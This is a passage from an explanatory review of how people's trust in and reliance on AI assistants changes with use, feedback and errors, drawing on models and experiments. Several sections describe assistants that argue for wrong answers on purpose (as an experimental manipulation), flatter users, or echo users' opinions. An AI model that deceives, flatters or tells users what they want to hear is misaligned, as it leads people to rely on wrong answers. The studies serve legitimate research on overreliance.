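On the calibrated-trust account, the analyst's trust in the assistant rises when she learns that a summary was right, falls when she learns that one was wrong, and should stay the same when she learns neither. Mere exposure and habit, by contrast, could both change her even if she never learned whether any summary was right.

### From Muir to Lee and See

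Lee and See trace the idea of calibration to Bonnie Muir's 1987 work. Muir also argued that trust in a machine develops in the same stages psychologists had described for trust between romantic partners. People first find the machine predictable, then dependable, and finally have faith in it. The analyst would first notice whether particular summaries proved accurate, and only later trust the assistant with kinds of filings she had never tested it on.

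Muir and Moray (1996) found the opposite order in experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators who had read what the automation was for had faith in it early on, and judgments of its dependability and predictability mattered later. But *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. FORRT's register of replications lists this attempt as failed in its entry for the original study, *Trust in automation. Part II*.

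Lee and See's own explanation does not depend on a fixed order. They distinguish information about performance (what the automation has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for), and argue that people base their trust on whichever is available. A new user of an assistant has usually read a description of it but has no record of its performance, so her trust starts from purpose. She can learn whether that trust was justified only once she has such a record.

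Muir and Moray also reported that trust fell at any sign of incompetence, even one that did not affect the plant's output, and otherwise changed very little with experience. This is evidence against the idea that mere exposure builds trust, though the failed replication weakens that evidence.

### Lee and Moray's equation

John Lee and Neville Moray put numbers on this kind of learning in 1992. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, by hand or with automatic controllers, and rated their trust in the system as they went. Sometimes a fault made the system deliver more or less than the operator had set. Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, later adapted for fighter pilots:

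trust now = 0.57 × trust before − 0.74 × fault now + 0.296 × fault before + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × performance before

The trust scale runs from 1 to 10, and the performance scale from 0 to 100% of the best possible result. Lee and Moray coded faults from 1 (15% off the setting) to 4 (35% off).

Suppose performance holds steady and a fault of size 2 occurs once. Trust immediately drops by 0.74 × 2, or 1.48 points. It is still 0.25 points below its old level one step later, and 0.14 points below two steps later. If the fault persists, trust keeps falling until it is about 2.1 points below its old level. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a thesis that used the same kind of plant, also found that the effects of faults were spread over several trials.

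The equation has no term for the number of uses. With no faults, trust settles at 9.1 if performance is 80 and at 6.8 if it is 60, however long the operator works. But if she starts below that level, her trust rises towards it, covering 43% of the remaining gap at each step, even though performance stays the same. A rise in trust over the first few uses therefore fits this account and mere exposure equally well. Unlike mere exposure, though, this account makes the final level of trust depend on performance.

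Lee and Moray's operators could observe how the plant was performing, but the analyst has no comparable measure of how good her summaries are. A fault she does not notice cannot lower her trust.

### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simpler rule, which makes it easier to see what happens when users miss errors. It keeps two running totals, a for successes and b for failures:

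trust = a / (a + b)

Each success the user sees adds w to a, and each failure adds v to b. The starting values of a and b represent her initial trust. Their ratio sets the level of that trust, and their sum sets how much evidence it takes to change it. The formula gives the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate, so researchers call this a Beta model.

If the analyst starts with a = 6 and b = 4, her trust is 0.60. With both weights equal to 1, one success raises her trust to 7/11, or 0.64, and one failure lowers it to 6/11, or 0.55. After a hundred outcomes, a single success or failure moves it by less than 0.01.

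Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' threat alerts were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model that used only the drones' record. That accuracy depended partly on the participants' own ratings. Guo and Yang gave the model each person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, and the error rose to 0.085 when they gave it only every 25th.

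For most participants, failures weighed more than successes (v was larger than w). If the system is right a fraction r of the time, trust in the long run settles at:

r × w / (r × w + (1 − r) × v)

If r = 0.8 and failures count double, trust ends up at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.67. A user who sees and learns from every outcome can therefore still end up 13 points below the system's reliability. People may also learn too slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found that people who got feedback on every trial moved their estimates only about half as far as probability theory requires.

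Some people hardly followed the rule, so an average learning curve can include people who barely learn. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust tracked the record, "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, found the same groups in another task. Their disbelievers were less extroverted and less agreeable, and had expected less of the robot. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) used the same updating rule and again found three types.

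The model also treats reliability as constant. Suppose the analyst has seen 100 outcomes, 80 of them good, and her trust is 86/110, or 0.78. A software update then cuts reliability to 65%. After another 100 outcomes, 65 of them good, her trust is 151/210, or 0.72, which is seven percentage points too high because the model gives old and new outcomes equal weight. Lee and Moray's equation gives old events much less weight, so trust calculated with it would fall faster. A user has to discount old evidence somewhat to keep her trust calibrated.

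### Errors that nobody notices

Guo and Yang assume that the user learns each outcome immediately, but the analyst does not learn them all right away. Suppose her trust starts at 0.60 and she receives 100 summaries, 80 of them correct. With equal weights of 1, her final trust depends on which outcomes she notices and how she counts the rest.

| What the analyst does | a | b | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
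| Notices all 20 errors | 86 | 24 | 0.78 |
| Notices five errors and counts the other 15 as successes | 101 | 9 | 0.92 |
| Notices no errors and counts everything as a success | 106 | 4 | 0.96 |
| Checks ten summaries, finds eight right and ignores the other 90 | 14 | 6 | 0.70 |
| Checks nothing and counts nothing | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |

An analyst who ends at 0.96 and one who ends at 0.60 may both have had no evidence of reliability. They differ only in whether they treat hearing no bad news as a sign that the summaries are reliable. The analyst who checked ten summaries is ten points below the correct value of 0.80, but further checks would bring her closer to it, whereas the analyst at 0.96 moves further from it with every summary she reads.

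If she notices no errors, her trust after n summaries is (6 + n) / (10 + n). That is 0.80 after ten summaries, 0.89 after 25 and 0.96 after 100, whether the assistant is right 60% or 95% of the time. Her trust rises quickly at first and then levels off, as the mere-exposure effect also predicts. Researchers therefore cannot tell from trust ratings alone whether a user is counting unnoticed errors as successes or has grown familiar with the assistant.

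Trust still has a different cause in the two cases. The first user mistakenly believes, and could say, that the assistant has never let her down. Showing her that she would have missed most errors should stop her trust from rising, but trust that came from familiarity should keep rising after the same warning.

Six months without complaints is also some evidence that an assistant is good, but how strong that evidence is depends on how many of its errors someone would have noticed. An analyst who knows that she notices about one error in four can infer from five noticed errors that the assistant made about 20, which brings her trust back to 0.78.

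### People who never check never learn

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. Trust leads people to use the automation, use lets them observe it, and what they observe changes their trust. With older automation, this loop can keep distrustful people from changing their minds, because an operator who runs a pump by hand never sees how well the automatic controller would have done. Lee and See suggest this may be one reason trust does not fully recover after a machine's reliability improves. The loop can also widen a small difference in initial trust, because one operator switches the automation on and sees it work while another never does.

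A user who trusts an AI assistant can be trapped too. The analyst has to open the filing to find out whether a summary is faithful, and the more she trusts the assistant, the less reason she sees to do so. Lee and See noted a milder form of this problem, in which operators may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates the same asymmetry. At each of 100 steps, 400 users solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check it, which takes effort. Users who check the answer learn whether it was right, while those who accept it unchecked get a weaker signal that favors the AI. Letting users learn from one another's experiences made their trust more alike but left average overreliance at about 0.30, on a measure that weights unchecked answers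 by how wrong they were. Overreliance rose to about 0.51 when users could also see peers accepting answers unchecked, which made them more inclined to do the same.

A simulation can show that such assumptions are enough to make checking collapse, but not that real offices behave this way. It suggests that checking can fall without trust rising first. For example, the analyst might stop opening filings because nobody around her opens them.

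A user who checks the assistant's work can still misjudge its reliability if she chooses badly what to check. If the analyst opens a filing only when its summary looks odd, the summaries she checks will be wrong more often than the rest, and she may conclude that the assistant is worse than it is. She will also miss every error in the summaries that look normal. To estimate how often the assistant is right, she would have to choose which summaries to check at random.

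### Whether checking falls as trust rises

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, describe how a decline in checking could reinforce itself. Each correct recommendation raises trust, and people put less effort into checking the next one. If nothing bad follows, the saved effort rewards them for skipping the check, so they skip more. A failure has a stronger effect in the opposite direction. The proposal combines calibrated trust, in which trust responds to outcomes, with habit, in which reward establishes the skipping.

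In one test, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the students could check each diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. After five or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Half of the students had also seen it fail once at the start.

Among students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses without an early failure, trust rose for the first three half-hour blocks, then fell slightly below its starting level after the first failure. Students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. Checking did not decline significantly over time in either group, even though trust rose in one.

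The early failure also made students less likely to accept the final wrong diagnosis: two of the 44 who had experienced one did so, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. A longer run of successes did not make students more careless. Among those without an early failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did after 20. The groups are too small to rule out a modest effect, but a self-reinforcing decline should have led more students to accept the wrong diagnosis after the longer run.

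*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) found that trust among people planning tasks with AI agents rose from 3.62 before the task to 5.54 during it, on a seven-point scale. The first rating was of language models in general and the second was of this particular system, so the two are not strictly comparable. Participants also checked intermediate results less in the second half of the session, but they were rushing to finish, which could explain the drop without any change in trust.

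In a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, however, *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) found almost no correlation between how much people trusted a chatbot and whether they said they double-check its information before acting on it (r = 0.01). Of those surveyed, 67% agreed that they double-check. When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation was −0.12, still not clearly different from zero. The survey used one question for each attitude and relied on people's own reports of how much they checked. It also compared different people at one time, so it does not show whether any of them checked less as their own trust grew.

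### When less checking is reasonable

Moray argued that monitoring that looks lax may be close to optimal, because it balances the effort of looking against the chance of a failure. *PA-User* (2026) illustrates this with simulated users who checked AI-generated and other content only when the stakes justified the effort. They checked 34.5% of items and discarded about 14% of those. This strategy reduced regret, the loss from wrong choices, most where the stakes were high. On a forum for simple explanations, where little was at stake, the simulated users almost never had reason to check, and regret was 0.172 with or without the strategy.

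This reasoning depends on the analyst's estimate of reliability, which may be wrong. If a check takes five minutes and a missed error wastes an hour, as before, checking stops being worthwhile once she thinks fewer than 5/60 of the summaries are wrong, a reliability above 91.7%. The analyst who noticed only a quarter of the errors ended with an estimate of 91.8%, so it would be sensible, given what she believes, for her to stop checking. But at the assistant's true reliability of 80%, checking would still save her time, and by stopping she loses her best means of finding out that her estimate is wrong.

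It is therefore reasonable to check less if that decision is based on earlier checks and the system and the task have not changed since. Occasional random checks can still be worthwhile when routine ones are not, because they can reveal a change. Suppose the analyst checks 20 of her 600 summaries at random, which takes 100 minutes over six months. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, she should find about one error. If it is right 80% of the time, she should find about four, and the chance that she finds none is about 1% (0.8 to the power of 20).

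### What the three accounts predict

The table shows what each account predicts if it alone is correct. The mere exposure and calibrated trust accounts are mainly about trust, whereas the habit account is about reliance and implies no particular change in trust.

| What varies | Mere exposure | Habit | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, when users see the outcomes | Trust rises equally for good and bad systems | Reliance grows equally, as long as use stays rewarding | Trust moves towards each system's reliability |
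| Accuracy, when outcomes stay hidden | No difference in trust | No difference in reliance | No difference in trust |
| Feedback, when the system is often wrong | Trust rises with or without it | Reliance continues for a while, even if feedback lowers trust | Trust falls with feedback and does not fall without it |
| Number of uses, when users see the outcomes | Trust rises, steeply at first | Reliance becomes automatic in familiar situations | Trust settles at a level that depends on reliability |
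| Number of uses, when outcomes stay hidden | Trust rises, steeply at first | Trust stays flat while checking falls | Trust stays flat, or rises if users count silence as success |

An experimenter could separate mere exposure from calibrated trust by having people use an inaccurate assistant many times and showing them every outcome. If trust starts above the assistant's reliability, it should fall under calibrated trust but rise under mere exposure. If the outcomes stay hidden, trust could rise under either account, so the experimenter would also have to warn half of the users that they would miss most errors. The warning should stop the rise under calibrated trust.

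Researchers can distinguish mere exposure from habit by changing the setting, for example with a new screen layout. If users stopped checking the assistant's answers because familiarity raised their trust, they should still not check after the change. If they stopped out of habit, they should start checking again without any change in their trust ratings.

To distinguish habit from calibrated trust, researchers can compare how trust and reliance change when users learn that an assistant is less accurate than they thought and have time to check its answers. Trust may fall under either account, but reliance should fall immediately only if trust is calibrated.

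## Experiments that vary accuracy and feedback within one session

An experimenter testing mere exposure against calibrated trust has to control how often an assistant is right and let only some users find out. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did both in the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

### An assistant with a controlled record

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. One question asked which is smoother, a billiard ball or an exact scale model of the Earth of the same size. Students got about half right, no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five questions with an assistant in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

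In the first three experiments, Jones and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 as the assistant and told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it defended the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of those conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the main measure was how often participants switched to its answer. This measures reliance, although Jones and colleagues often call it trust.

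In the first two experiments, the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation was correct for about half of the participants, regardless of how accurate it had been earlier. Any difference between the groups in how often they switched was therefore probably due to their experience in the first four conversations.

### Results with and without feedback

In Experiment 1, 123 undergraduates saw the correct answer after each conversation. When the assistant had always been right, 95% switched to its answer in the fifth conversation, compared with 61% when it had always been wrong. In Experiment 2, another 128 undergraduates followed the same procedure but never saw the correct answers. They switched about equally often whatever the assistant's record.

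| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, conversations | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in some way other than feedback. Participants had also been unsure about the fifth question, which made them easy to sway. To address both problems in Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 undergraduates to receive feedback or not. Each student's fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

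Among the students who talked with the assistant and received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer if the assistant had always been right before, and 21% did so if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The 10-point difference without feedback was well within what chance could produce, so there is no reason to think students preferred the worse assistant.

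The percentages from different experiments are not directly comparable, because unsure people change their answers more readily. Jones and colleagues estimated a participant's probability of switching by chance as (1 − c) / 2, where c is their confidence in their first answer. That gives about 40% for the fifth question in Experiment 1 and 3% in Experiment 3. In Experiment 1, 61% of participants followed an assistant that had been wrong four times, which is only about 21 points above chance. The 48% in Experiment 3 is more worrying, because those students had been nearly certain of a correct answer.

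Reliance therefore depended on accuracy only when students could see the outcomes, as the calibrated-trust account predicts. But students in Experiment 1 did not learn to ignore the assistant even after four errors in a row.

### Whether repeated use raised reliance

In Experiment 2, Jones and colleagues found no tendency for people to follow the assistant more in later conversations than in the first, whether it had been right or wrong. If mere exposure increases reliance, people should have followed it more over time even without feedback. Longer conversations did not persuade more people either, and in Experiment 2 each additional message was associated with slightly less persuasion.

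One group in Experiment 3 seemed to be an exception. Students who talked to an always-right assistant without feedback adopted its answer in 65% of disagreements in the first conversation and 100% in the fourth. The 100% figure comes from only 18 conversations, and the rate fell to 38% in the fifth, when the assistant argued against an answer they were nearly sure of. Students whose assistant was always wrong had the same number of conversations but showed no such rise. Familiarity should have affected both groups, so good arguments or chance are more likely to explain the rise.

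Five conversations should have been enough for a familiarity effect of the kind Zajonc found to begin to appear. In his study, ratings of invented words rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so half of the rise between the first exposure and the 25th happened by the fifth (log 5 / log 25 = 0.5).

A small rise could still have gone unnoticed. In Experiment 2, only 35 students had the always-wrong assistant, and it disagreed with each of them twice in the first four conversations. There were therefore about 18 disagreements at each of those four positions, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. Exposure could also have raised students' trust without changing what they did, and Jones and colleagues asked for ratings of the assistant only once, at the end.

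The experiments hardly test the habit account. Conversations in Experiment 1 lasted 1.2 minutes on average, so a typical student spent about six minutes with the assistant. The volunteers in Lally's study typically needed about two months to form a habit. Jones and colleagues also asked students to give a reason for each new answer, which encourages them to think about a decision that a habitual user would make automatically.

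The assistant also differed from those people use at work, which make mistakes by accident and rarely argue with their users. It argued for wrong answers on purpose and contradicted every participant in the last conversation. Participants earned nothing for being right, so they may have thought less carefully than someone whose job depended on the answer. Three of the four experiments used students at one American university.

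### Reliance that starts high

The students in Experiment 1 readily followed the assistant from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to distrust it until it had proved reliable. When it disagreed with them in the first conversation, 80% of the always-right group and 77% of the half-right group adopted its answer. By the fourth conversation, the rate had risen to 95% in the always-right group and fallen to 54% in the half-right group. In the always-wrong group, it fell from 56% to 35%.

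Experiment 4 compared AI with human advisers. Jones and colleagues recruited 386 American adults online and analysed the decisions of 263 of them. The adviser was either OpenAI's newer model GPT-5 or another participant who had to argue for an assigned answer. All the decision-makers received feedback. The first time the adviser disagreed with them, 83% adopted the AI's answer and 50% adopted the human's. After four correct answers, the rates were 90% and 51%.

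The AI's rise from 83% to 90% was not statistically significant. The comparison was somewhat biased against the account in which trust grows, because the adviser defended a true answer more often in the first conversation than in the last. Jones and colleagues corrected for this in one exploratory analysis and found a significant rise, from 74% to 90%, but a second correction gave a weaker result. A good record may therefore increase reliance somewhat, but these participants had seen the correct answers, so the increase is not evidence that exposure alone has this effect.

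High reliance in the first conversation could also mean that the AI argued well. Its messages were about four times as long as those of the human advisers, who had to argue against their own original answer about half the time. In Experiment 3, some students saw only a one-line message from "The LLM Assistant" giving an answer without a reason. Of these students, 17% adopted its answer to the final question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Much of the assistant's influence therefore seems to have come from its arguments, and an assistant can persuade someone who did not particularly trust it beforehand.

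Other experiments measured people's initial attitudes more directly. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which university students at first considered an automated decision aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

*Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026) measured initial reliance in a game with virtual money. In each of seven rounds, 132 students in China received 100 coins and decided how many to let a chatbot invest. A hidden research assistant wrote the chatbot's messages. Students entrusted an average of 71 coins before seeing any result and 76 after the first gain. After a planned loss in the fourth round, the average fell from 76 to 71. An introductory video had praised the company's algorithm, which may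 have raised the initial amount.

The chatbot's manner also affected how much students relied on it before they had seen any results. In the first round, students it addressed as "friend" entrusted 76 coins, while those it addressed as "master" entrusted 66. But the two groups' trust ratings after that round did not differ significantly.

### Where initial trust comes from

Few people who take part in an experiment are using a chatbot for the first time. The students in Jones's experiments may have used similar assistants many times, and their high starting reliance could have come from earlier exposure, earlier good results or both. A few more encounters added little to that reliance, but the experiments cannot show how it arose.

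Biswas and colleagues studied how people carry trust from one task to another. Their 240 participants used the same AI system to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, ten times each and in random order. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Before each answer, participants chose whether to let the AI decide or to decide themselves. Afterwards they saw whether the AI was right and estimated its chance of being right next time.

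Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. For every ten points higher their estimate was at the end of one task, they began the next about three points higher. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the new starting estimate when the analysis left out participants' own final estimates, which would not be expected if optimistic people were simply giving high estimates throughout. Since the order of tasks was random, this suggests that experience with one task changed what people expected of the next.

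This suggests another way the analyst's trust could grow. Suppose she also uses her assistant to correct emails, where she can see that it does well. She might then trust its summaries of company filings more without ever checking one, because she has seen evidence of its accuracy on a different task.

Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of trust in automation gave starting estimates about eight points higher. Those who knew more about AI also gave slightly higher ones.

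### How visible errors change trust

When users can see outcomes, trust can fall as well as rise with repeated use. Yu et al. (2019) found that people began with different levels of trust in a simple decision aid, but their trust moved towards the aid's actual accuracy. Trust rose if the aid was more than 70% accurate and fell if it was less accurate than that. A general effect of familiarity would have raised trust in both cases.

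People often adjust too slowly, however. Biswas and colleagues, whose participants moved only about half as far as probability theory requires, calculated the required change after each answer as follows:

required change = (outcome − estimate) / (n + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, t is the number of outcomes seen so far in the task, and n is the weight of the participant's initial belief. The researchers worked out n by asking participants beforehand how a correct or an incorrect answer would change their minds. Suppose a participant starts at 70% with n = 9, and the AI's first answer is wrong. Her estimate should fall by 0.70 / 10, or seven points. At the participants' average rate, it would fall by less than four points. The benchmark was based on participants' own predictions, so this means they changed their minds more slowly than they had expected to.

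The order and seriousness of errors may also matter. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people played a military operator or a social-media moderator and looked at 14 images that an AI had classified. The AI either made no mistakes or labelled one harmless image as dangerous. The mistake came first, last or at a random point, and participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 at the end.

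Trust averaged 2.72 when a serious mistake came last and 3.35 when a minor one did, although the AI had been right 13 times out of 14 in both cases. A model that counts successes and failures, like Guo and Yang's, could produce this difference only if it gave serious failures more weight. It would also ignore when failures occurred, whereas Lee and Moray's equation gives recent faults more influence.

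The evidence on timing is weak. The 16 groups had about 23 people each, and comparisons between individual groups were significant only in the military setting. The combined effect of timing and seriousness was no longer significant when people who had seen no mistake were excluded. Freel and colleagues also measured trust only once, so trust that was low after a mistake in the last image might have recovered after a few more images without mistakes.

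### What users notice without feedback

Students in Experiment 2 noticed some of the assistant's errors. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how often it said something incorrect, they rated the always-right assistant 3.0 and the other two 4.0 each. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they adopted the always-right assistant's answer 83% of the time and the always-wrong assistant's answer 53% of the time. But in the fifth conversation, they followed both about equally.

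Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. The analyst might likewise spot a mistake in a summary about a company she knows well, correct it, and forward the next summary unread. Students also knew little about the fifth question, which made errors hard to spot.

This gap between judgment and behaviour was less clear in Experiment 3, where students' estimates of how often the assistant was wrong depended on its actual accuracy only if they had received feedback. Even without feedback, though, students who had talked to the always-wrong assistant rated it as less persuasive and more deceptive. There is therefore modest evidence that users notice unreliability without acting on it.

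Users without feedback can also judge an assistant's accuracy by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021) tested this in three randomised experiments, reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. People who had no information about a model's performance relied on it according to how often it agreed with them on cases they felt sure about. The influence of agreement changed once they learned how well the model performed overall.

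Using agreement in this way can be sensible. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) explains why for questions with two possible answers. If the user is right a fraction p of the time, the adviser is right a fraction a of the time, and their errors are independent, then:

agreement = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

A user who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 95% accurate adviser on 77% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 56%, so she can learn something about an adviser's accuracy from how often they agree. But if she is right only half the time, she will agree with both on 50% of questions, so the rate of agreement won't help her tell them apart.

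Jones's students were in that second position, since they got about half of the questions right. The assistant also agreed with every student in two of the first four conversations, so students could not have judged its accuracy from how often it agreed with them. These experiments therefore show what happens when users have no feedback and can't learn from agreement. People who know the subject may judge an assistant better without feedback than those students did.

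She could also do worse with an assistant that adapts its answers to her opinions, since it would agree with her every time but be right only as often as she is. Flattery may mislead people in a similar way. In Jones's conversations, participants had about two and a half times the odds of adopting the assistant's answer when the opening message flattered them. Jones and colleagues did not randomly assign flattery, so it may not have caused the difference.

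### Who checks the answers

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) let participants check a chatbot's answers if they wanted to, whereas Jones's participants were not allowed to look anything up. The 199 participants were given six difficult factual questions, each with the chatbot's answer already on the screen, and three of the answers were correct. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

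Most people either always checked or never did. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited a website other than an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants were no more likely to visit such a site when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They also did not visit fewer sites as they worked through the questions, so this short test gives no sign that checking fades with use.

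In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check other websites. In Pyae's survey, however, trust was almost unrelated to how much people said they double-checked. Yazan and colleagues recorded what people did, which is stronger evidence about behaviour than self-reports, although their six hard questions may not represent everyday use.

People who checked an answer did not necessarily learn whether it was correct. Those who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, perhaps because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which online sources conflict. Using other AI tools was associated with greater accuracy. An analyst who checks a summary against a news article instead of the original filing could similarly become more confident in an error.

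Half of the participants had a warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". The warm version did not change how much people checked. When the chatbot was wrong, however, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high for the warm version as for the neutral one. People with the warm version were not significantly less accurate, presumably because many who rejected the neutral chatbot's wrong answer chose another wrong one. The effect of warmth on agreement was no longer significant when the analysis included the questions the chatbot answered correctly, so the effect needs replication.

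Yazan and colleagues interpret their results as showing that prior trust determines whether people check. But they measured trust after the six questions, when people who had checked might already have found some of the chatbot's three errors. Low trust could therefore have resulted from checking as well as caused it. Measuring trust before the first question would have helped separate these effects.

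## Experiments that follow users for days or weeks

Researchers have to measure a person's trust more than once to see how it changes, preferably over a longer period than the few minutes that students spent with the assistant in Jones and colleagues' study. Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions still take place in a single session, according to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), but a few have followed people for between five days and five weeks. In these, the researchers decided how often people should use the assistant, so heavy use can't simply be a result of high trust, as it can when people choose for themselves.

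### Three sessions with a house-hunting assistant

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, asked people to find homes on a mock rental website in three sessions, two days apart. Each session had two searches, each showing 12 homes. Only one home met all the requirements, such as a rent limit, and participants earned a 25p bonus for finding it. They could look through the homes themselves or ask an assistant for a suggestion, which they could check by opening the home's details.

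In each of the three sessions, the assistant was either right both times or wrong both times, so there were eight possible records. Tolmeijer and colleagues randomly assigned participants to these records and measured trust after each session with a twelve-item questionnaire, scored from 1 to 7. Of the 255 people who began, 203 finished and 201 entered the analysis. The trust results exclude another 26 because they had never consulted the assistant.

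Average trust across all eight groups did not change from one session to the next. In every session the assistant was right for four groups and wrong for the other four, so the effects of accuracy should roughly cancel out. A general effect of familiarity would still show up in the average, but none appeared. Errors could have hidden such an effect if they lowered trust more than successes raised it, and three sessions may be too few for a small effect to show.

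Trust depended strongly on the assistant's record. It fell when the assistant was right in one session and wrong in the next. In the group whose assistant was always wrong, trust fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. The share of that group who consulted the assistant fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last. Among people who consulted an assistant that was always right, the share who submitted its suggestion rose from 35% to 89%.

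A good record did not make people careless. Some participants had an assistant that was right for two sessions and wrong in the third. In each of the last two searches, 11% of those who looked at its wrong suggestion submitted it. In the group whose assistant had always been wrong, the figures were 13% and 14%. Each percentage represents only one or two people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Checking was also much easier than it is for the analyst, because the requirements were on the screen and the home's details were one click away.

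Tolmeijer and colleagues concluded that first impressions matter. People whose assistant was right only in the first session reported higher average trust over the three sessions than people whose assistant was right only in the last. But slow learning would produce the same difference even if first impressions had no special weight. Suppose trust starts at 4 and moves halfway towards 6 after a right session and halfway towards 2 after a wrong one:

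| Assistant's record | After session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, wrong | 5.00 | 3.50 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 3.00 | 2.50 | 4.25 | 3.25 |

An early success raises the average trust rating more than a late one because it still has some effect on later ratings, although the person who saw the late success ends with more trust. Other comparisons in the experiment also suggest that the effect of a bad start need not last. Among people whose assistant was wrong at first and then right twice, trust rose after the second session and again after the third. Their average trust did not differ significantly from that of people who had their one bad session later.

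Another experiment from 2021 tested whether a good record protects trust from a later error. Each day for seven days, participants read a text and took a quiz on it, with help from an assistant that recommended which passages to study. The researchers secretly prepared the recommendations. Participants whose assistant eventually gave a faulty recommendation then trusted it less than those whose assistant was always accurate. Explaining to participants, after the fault, how the assistant worked did not restore trust significantly faster. The researchers had first tried a seven-week version, but only 13 of its 75 participants finished.

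Both experiments predate ChatGPT, so they reveal little about how much people trust current assistants. But they show that trust responds to errors over several days when people can see them, as the calibrated-trust account predicts.

### Fifteen days of recipes

Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion at First Sight?*, had people in the Netherlands talk to a recipe assistant once a day for 15 weekdays. The assistant asked what they felt like eating and suggested a dish. Participants rated their trust in it on days 5, 10 and 15, using 11 statements about its competence, honesty and concern for their interests. Everyone used the same assistant on the same schedule, so there was no comparison group. Of the 402 people who completed the recruitment stage, 246 answered all three questionnaires, and 242 of those were included in the analysis.

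Average trust changed little, from 4.76 on day 5 to 4.74 on day 10 and 4.81 on day 15, on a scale from 1 to 7. Over that time the assistant learned more of each person's preferences, such as how long they were willing to cook, which could have raised trust. Individuals' ratings were also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.76 between day 5 and day 10 and 0.87 between day 10 and day 15.

These results are evidence against a steady rise in trust with use, but trust could have risen early, before the first measurement. Participants had already talked to the assistant once during recruitment, so by day 5 they had used it about six times. If trust followed the logarithmic curve that Zajonc found for liking, about 65% of the rise between the first and 16th encounters would have happened by the sixth (log 6 / log 16 ≈ 0.65). The high ratings on day 5 could also reflect trust that participants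 had from the start, since most were already familiar with virtual assistants.

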